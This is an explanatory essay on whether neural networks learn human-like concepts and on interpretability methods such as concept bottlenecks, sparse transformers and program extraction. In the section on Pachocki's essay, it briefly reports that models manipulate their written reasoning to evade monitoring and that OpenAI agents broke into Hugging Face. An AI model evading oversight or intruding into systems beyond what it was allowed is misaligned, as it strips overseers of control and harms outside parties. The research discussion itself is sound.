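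A latent can remain uncertain given the data, as a coin's exact bias does after any finite number of tosses. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever such a latent nearly meets the conditions, some exact function of the data does too. Other researchers found an error in the proof, and Lorell published a computer-checked replacement in August 2026. The new proof guarantees that the exact function's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the uncertain latent, and later work reduced the factor to 96. Even with the smaller factor, if the uncertain latent's error is 0.01 bits, the function's error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.96 bits. This is almost no guarantee for a yes-or-no feature, which carries at most one bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

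### What the theorem needs

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and use latents that explain the whole connection between the parts. A natural latent must also exist, which means that the two parts share some quantity and are otherwise unrelated.

Chess rarely meets these conditions. If a game's moves are split in the middle, the position there almost completely determines which later moves are legal, so it comes close to mediating between the earlier moves and the legality of later ones. But the later moves don't usually reveal the whole position, so redundancy fails. King danger fails mediation, because two positions with equally exposed kings can lead to very different games. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why probes can detect threats to the king in AlphaZero's network.

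Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees less than interpretability researchers need. It guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but puts no limit on how complicated that function is. For example, Bob's latent can be the raw results of the first ten tosses, which determine the coin even though Bob has computed nothing. Similarly, a network's input may determine a concept that no simple probe can read from it.

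Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to represent a natural latent directly, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation. This prediction about training is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts but explains this differently. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different, because both have to swim fast and efficiently. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and their bodies evolved a different shape. On this view, learners share concepts when they have similar data, goals and machinery, and may stop sharing them if any of these changes.

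The post's main example is image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these classifiers required changes that people could recognise. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow.

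The images still came from the same source, so the closer match with human concepts must have come from the change in how the classifiers processed them. This counts against the idea that photographs alone lead every good learner to the human concept of a mountain. However, people see objects from many distances, and so at many levels of detail, and the new method may have supplied information about the world that single photographs leave out.

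Some readers of the post doubted that the two hypotheses differ much. Wings evolved several times because the physics of flight allows few solutions, so convergence among animals is evidence about the world. In practice, the hypotheses differ in how much a learner can change before it loses a concept. If "apple" is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should survive large changes to the learner's design and training, but if it is only convergent, researchers have to find out which changes it survives.

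### Which human concepts are natural

The third premise is easier to accept for trees than for justice. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice may depend on social instincts that evolved in people and that a network doesn't have. Concepts also differ between cultures. Some ancient cultures, for example, had no number zero.

Wentworth replies that concepts depend on experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. He also separates human values from the things that people value, such as trees and other people. He has given a probability of at least 85% that the hypothesis is true and that the things people value are natural abstractions, but he is less sure that the values themselves are. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, also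 covers unnatural abstractions in humans.

A concept can also become useful because people use it. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have little in common physically, but anyone who wants to predict what people do needs the concept of money. Even arbitrary human concepts can therefore be useful to a network trained on human behaviour. As with the parts of speech in BERT, a match between the network's concepts and ours may show only that the data came from people.

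Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the hypothesis for the concepts that matter most. In 2022 he wrote that a powerful AI's thoughts would not be built from human concepts and would be alien "on a staggering scale". In a later, more graded view, he expects some agreement on concepts that only predict the natural world, such as electrons, less on concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least on concepts that depend on the mind using them. For example, whether a proof is "easy to understand" depends partly on the reader. A system that never experiences effort may have no such concept, or may have several that classify proofs differently.

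Wentworth considers this their main disagreement, and thinks Yudkowsky's position has about a 10 to 20% chance of being right. Most results from board games fit both views. Which piece stands on a square is a fact about the board, so networks could share that concept with us even on Yudkowsky's graded view. King safety is closer to the kind of concept they disagree about, because it partly depends on the player. A player who could calculate every line to the end of the game would need to know only whether a position is won, drawn or lost, not how safe the king is.

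### Legibility that rises and then falls

If human concepts suit minds with human limits, networks may be easiest to understand when they are about as capable as people. This conjecture seems to have first appeared in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in November 2019 after long discussions with Olah. It includes Olah's graph of how interpretability changes as models become more capable.

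The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the full concepts they need, so they rely on rough substitutes. Near human ability, the concepts become clear and familiar. Beyond human ability, Olah expected them to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. This supports the curve's rise but not its fall. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Olah speculated that it must have concepts that human players lack. He hoped that people could learn them with effort, and expected the effort to increase as networks moved further along the curve. So the fall he had in mind is that networks become harder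 to understand, with no definite point at which understanding becomes impossible. Hubinger thought that people with help from AI systems might avoid the fall altogether.

Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, doubted even the evidence for the rise. A classifier can seem to use human concepts on ordinary photographs, while the images that activate its neurons most strongly don't look like anything familiar. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't read most of them from the brain's wiring.

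Filan suggested Go as a test, because Go programs were already far stronger than people. He knew of no one who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. The later study in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was an attempt at this for chess, and its results were modest.

Chess gives no clear sign so far that networks rely less on known concepts as they get stronger. Probes could still predict Stockfish's handwritten score from the fully trained, superhuman AlphaZero, but these probes would miss any unfamiliar concepts AlphaZero had added. A better test would measure how much of a network's choice of moves the known concepts explain, and whether that share falls in stronger networks. Researchers would have to give each network the same search and the same positions, because a change in either could also change the share.

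### Pachocki's "alien mind"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes mainly about alignment and monitoring in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. He describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He doesn't claim that the systems' internal features match fewer human concepts, and he gives no measurements of this, though the essay's title might suggest that he sides with Yudkowsky.

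His main concern is how systems generalise. Machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so he thinks people can't assume that it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would. He also reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning, because the models have become better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down. These are problems with reading text, and they give little evidence about whether researchers could read the same information from activations.

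One of his examples shows why the difference between having a concept and acting on it matters. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they did not try to manipulate people, but they took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. They may have had a different concept of what was forbidden. Or they may have had the human concept but given it too little weight, much as Maia-2 at low ratings represents threats but often ignores them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would make the first explanation less likely but would not rule out the second.

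### Observations that would separate the views

Wentworth's view, the convergent abstraction post and even Yudkowsky's graded view are all consistent with a network agreeing with people on many ordinary inputs, so finding more of that agreement does little to decide between them. The evidence that separately trained networks often place the same inputs near each other has this limitation.

Researchers could learn more by changing the learner. They could train networks with different designs, goals, senses and amounts of computing power in the same simulated world, then look for the same concept in each. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that natural concepts will survive most of these changes. If a concept disappeared whenever researchers removed one feature of the architecture, that would favour the convergent account.

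Researchers can also search for inputs that activate a feature as strongly as possible. If a feature for harm matches the human concept, people should judge those inputs to be extremely harmful. If the inputs look harmless or meaningless, the feature matched the concept only on familiar cases. The network might still have the concept, because another feature or combination of features might match it better.

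A third test is how long the translation is. Wentworth describes an extreme version of the alien view in which a faithful description of a human concept in the system's own concepts would be too long for the system to hold. Picking out one feature from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. If a human concept corresponds to a weighted sum of 100 features, and each weight takes 8 bits, then listing the features and their weights takes 100 × (14 + 8) = 2,200 bits. A longer description usually requires more labelled examples, and leaves more room for a translation that fits the examples but fails elsewhere.

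If such descriptions grew longer with each stronger generation of networks, that would support Yudkowsky's view and the falling part of Olah's curve, whereas descriptions that stayed short would support Wentworth's view. Researchers would have to compare several dictionaries per network, because the descriptions' length also depends on the dictionary.

### What chess can show about harm and honesty

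A closed game such as chess is an easy case for shared concepts, because the rules never change and every player sees the whole board. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* expects chess learners to share many representations, but thinks that the representations learned in a more open game, such as *Age of Empires*, would depend more on the path that learning takes. Agreement in chess is therefore weak evidence about open-ended subjects. Widespread disagreement in such an easy case would have been stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

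Harm and honesty depend on things that are absent from chess. Deciding whether an action harms someone requires knowing whose interests count and what would have happened otherwise. Honesty depends on how what a speaker says relates to what the speaker believes, and a chess move is not a statement. An AI system's concept of its own honesty also involves its own internal states, so it is among the concepts on which Yudkowsky expects the least agreement.

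A game with hidden cards and messages between players would be a closer test. Code could determine whether a message contradicts the cards its sender has seen, and researchers could check whether networks that learned only by playing have a feature for such lies. They could then test the feature on messages that are true but misleading. A network that learned only to detect contradictions would miss these, although people would call many of them dishonest.

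## Reading networks and building readable ones

The four claims about shared features matter for different tasks: monitoring a model, editing it, checking how it works and applying findings to other models.

### What each claim permits

A monitor only has to read a feature, but must do so correctly on unfamiliar inputs. Evo 2's prophage feature, for example, was unreliable on some new genomes. A lie detector with the same flaw could pass every test its builders ran and still miss lies in new situations.

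Changing a model's behavior by editing a feature works only if the model uses that feature, and preferably the feature affects nothing else. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights and a built-in list of concepts. To stop it from writing about publishing, the team subtracted the publishing concept's contribution from the score of every possible next token. The scores for "ISBN" and "Publisher" fell as intended, but those for "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept had been lowering them. The team fixed this by subtracting the contribution only from the scores that the concept raises.

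Researchers who know a model's procedure can predict mistakes they have never seen. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how a small OpenAI model trained on Python code decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal from the open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The team therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did.

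The same long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the explanation was useful beyond the model it came from. This doesn't prove that the other models also take an average, since a model could fail to track brackets in a long text for other reasons. Other findings have carried over less well, such as Usama and Chang's probe for correct answers, which did barely better than guessing on other models.

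### Predicting named concepts first

Researchers can also design networks to be legible from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only those predictions to produce its answer:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here *x* is the input, ĉ is a list with one score per concept, and ŷ is the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a model of this form that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct the bone-spur score, and the grade changes accordingly.

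The team compared three ways of training. Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concepts and *f* to predict the answer from their true values. Sequential training teaches *g* first and then trains *f* on its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

loss = error in the answer + λ · (total error in the concepts)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on getting the concepts right.

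| Model | Typical error in the arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

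Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes for the bird attributes on an ordinary network that had learned to name the species. The probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. The attributes were therefore less readable in the ordinary network than in models trained on them directly.

However, the equations restrict only how the network gets from concept scores to an answer. In the bird data, all birds of a species have the same attribute labels, so a network could recognise the species first and then list its attributes. Its answer would still be computed from the named concepts, even though the network had inferred the attributes from the species, the reverse of the reasoning the concepts seem to show.

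### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score can also contain information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then predicted from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values could not help. Guessing would be right half the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

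It could do this because the scores were not exactly zero. Suppose a 9 gets a score of 0.04 for "is a 4" because it looks a little like one, and a 0 gets 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the difference helps identify the digit. Researchers call this leakage.

Joint training can make leakage worse, because leaking improves the network's answers. In another test, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign, but otherwise it depends on the third number. The best possible ranking from the two true concepts puts a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model reached 99.9%, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third number. Someone who corrected one of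 the scores could erase this information without knowing it.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the fine differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about a digit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage does not directly affect a model's performance. This also makes leakage easy to overlook.

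Researchers have since developed ways to measure it. One measure, used in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), compares how much information the predicted and true values of a concept carry about the answer:

leakage = I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, averaged over its concepts, and an energy-based design scored 0.002. The energy-based result is less impressive than it looks because that model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. There is therefore no reason for its concept scores to leak information, but they also don't explain the answer.

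*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage differently, by retraining the model after giving each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. The paper's own design passed, while an earlier one leaked strongly. So leakage is avoidable, at least in image classifiers with a fixed list of categories.

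### A concept layer in a large language model

A language model has to write about almost anything, so no short list of concepts will do. Guide Labs used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, it splits its activations into three parts:

activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels. Because it simply adds the parts together, the team can calculate exactly how much each concept raises or lowers a token's score.

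Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. In smaller experiments that isolated the layer, the team found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

The gain in legibility is harder to judge. On average, 87.6% of the contributions to a token's score come from concepts and the rest from the remainder, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output people could explain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses "bypass" for a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. Steerling-8B has two bypasses, the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

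Guide Labs also reports that larger models scored better on all four of its measures of interpretability. Three of the measures track things that training directly rewards, such as predicting the concept labels, so the higher scores may partly reflect that larger models are better at meeting their training objectives. The transformer that computes the concepts is as hard to read as any other.

### Networks with few connections

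Gao and colleagues limited their network's connections so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few places, but they did not specify which concepts the network should use. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

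They then wrote 20 simple Python tasks. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they fixed every other part at its average activation. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A programmer might similarly store the opening mark in a variable and look it up later.

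The sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Interpreting each of three circuits also took a researcher about a day. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

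Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse model people can understand without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the removal mattered. A rule counted only if it also worked on new text. They found such rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao's team and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps a great deal, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack such a rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

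Limiting how many neurons can be active at once takes less compute. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active for any token. Another language model described the neurons and used the descriptions to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%), compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same performance. A typical circuit in this model had 12 neurons, but it explained a single prediction, whereas the circuits from Gao's team had to work for a whole task.

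### When a small circuit is the wrong one

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not be the one the network uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that does something absurd, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. He found one with about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time. A search that can remove parts of a network can apparently create a behaviour as well as find one, much like the flexible maps that seemed to reveal a carry in Llama.

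Another of his tests used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The sentences used to search for circuits always had two people of different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Many of the circuits were nearly always wrong on these sentences.

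Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao's team set them to their averages. He thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. There is also stronger evidence for the OpenAI bracket circuit than its size, since Gao's team used it to predict correctly that the complete model would fail on long lists.

### Turning a trained network into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to recover a whole program from an ordinary transformer. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A line of RASP can select positions in a text, average the values there, or transform the value at each position.

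The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent program. This works only if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its activations. The program has separate lines for each path through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The method then deletes lines that barely affect the output and replaces tables of learned numbers with named operations where it can. Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if its output matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

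One four-layer network learned to find the most common letter in a text. Its first translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines. The final program has three lines, which compute each letter's share of the text and pick the letter with the largest share. For "abaca", the shares are 0.6 for *a* and 0.2 each for *b* and *c*, so it picks *a*.

Another program checks brackets that may be nested up to four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every text, and allows another opening bracket if

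opening share − closing share < 4 × marker share

After the marker and "(()", opening brackets have a share of 2/4, closing brackets 1/4 and the marker 1/4. The difference between the bracket shares is 1/4, which is less than 1, so another opening bracket is allowed. The marker appears only once, so its share shrinks at the same rate as the others and the comparison works at any length. The OpenAI model also averages over brackets, but it fails on long lists because it compares the average with a fixed threshold. Both networks can be described as averaging the brackets, but we need the exact program to tell which of them will fail.

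The networks had at most four layers and trained on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols. Where a network also worked on longer inputs, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed for every network that could not handle longer inputs, perhaps because those networks contained no short program.

An earlier paper, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024), addressed an easier case by recovering programs from transformers compiled directly from RASP code. More than 70% of the recovered programs were equivalent to the originals. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program, but they suggest that parts of one might, such as the part that copies repeated text.

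### Explaining engine moves with motifs

In chess, researchers can explain a system's choices without examining its internals. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write short Python functions, called motifs, that return true or false for a position. Their method, BinProp, keeps a motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp also rejects most motifs that largely duplicate another.

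To explain why Stockfish rates one move above another, BinProp generates positions that could follow each move and searches for motifs that distinguish the two sets of positions. It ranks each motif by multiplying the gap between the sets by how well the motif fits these positions.

Press and Golubev tested the chosen motifs on three groups of eight new positions. One group followed the better move, another followed the worse move, and the third followed the better move and then a mistake that threw away the advantage. The third group helps detect superficial explanations, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which might separate the two moves in one game but remain true after the mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

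When Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote the motifs, the average score was 0.296, compared with 0.031 when the researchers simply asked the model for an explanation. BinProp improved the scores of all eight language models they tried, and it also worked for Go, draughts and shogi.

The scores are still low. A function that tossed a coin for every position would average about 0.35, because it would usually get a few positions right in each group. This comparison is a little unfair to the motifs, because positions within a group are similar and a motif that fails on one often fails on most of them. Still, the low scores mean that a typical explanation is unreliable on at least one group. Better motifs were often available, since the average rose to 0.660 when the researchers used the test answers to pick the best of the motifs selected by all eight models.

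In a blind comparison, 15 titled players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference.

Many of the motifs are familiar, such as a lead in material or having both bishops. The language models were trained on text about chess, so this familiarity isn't independent evidence that such features are natural. It also doesn't show that Stockfish's network has them, because Press and Golubev never examine the network's activations. They state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's reasoning.

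### The price of legibility

| Approach | Largest system | What people can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | Image classifiers | The step from concepts to answer | Up to 7 points of accuracy, plus concept labels |
| Concept layer (Guide Labs) | 8 billion weights | Each named concept's effect on the next token | Labels for a trillion tokens and a small loss in performance |
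| Few connections (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Program extraction (Huang and colleagues) | Four layers | The whole procedure, in successful cases | Up to 10% of outputs may differ |
| Motifs (Press and Golubev) | Full-strength game engines | Differences between the resulting positions | No evidence about the engine's own reasoning |

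The approaches that work on the largest systems provide the least information about how those systems compute. Fully readable systems can also perform worse. Stockfish gained about 90 Elo points when its developers replaced its handwritten evaluation with a network.

### Legible models or better tools

Guide Labs argues that developers should build interpretability into training, because tools applied afterwards explain a model that was not trained to make those explanations valid. If a concept layer has little downside at any scale, developers have few reasons to leave it out.

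In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, calls the need to train a special model a downside of his method, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean. His team expects that sparse models will never match the most capable ordinary ones. It hopes to use sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary models, or to train a sparse counterpart for one important behaviour, such as deception.

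The team made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small adapters that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for the colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

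Other researchers work directly on ordinary models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that they can describe a language model's computation as sparsely with its own neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If so, researchers could trace circuits without first training a sparse autoencoder.

But tools of this kind can mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a popular one on a small network whose procedure was known. The tool could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. Someone who relied on that account to check the network would be checking a procedure the network doesn't follow.

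Legible models can help test interpretability tools because the right answers are already known. Korznikov and colleagues tested two kinds of sparse dictionary on their story model, since they knew which direction each neuron adds to the activations. The closest match to each true direction had an average cosine of 0.709 in a transcoder and 0.465 in a sparse autoencoder. Even the transcoder recovered the directions only roughly, although they had given it the right number of features.

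Both approaches assume that a capable model's computation has a description short enough for people to use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for complex tasks. In that case, a sparse model would need circuits too large to read, and even a perfectly accurate tool for interpreting ordinary models would produce an explanation too long to read.
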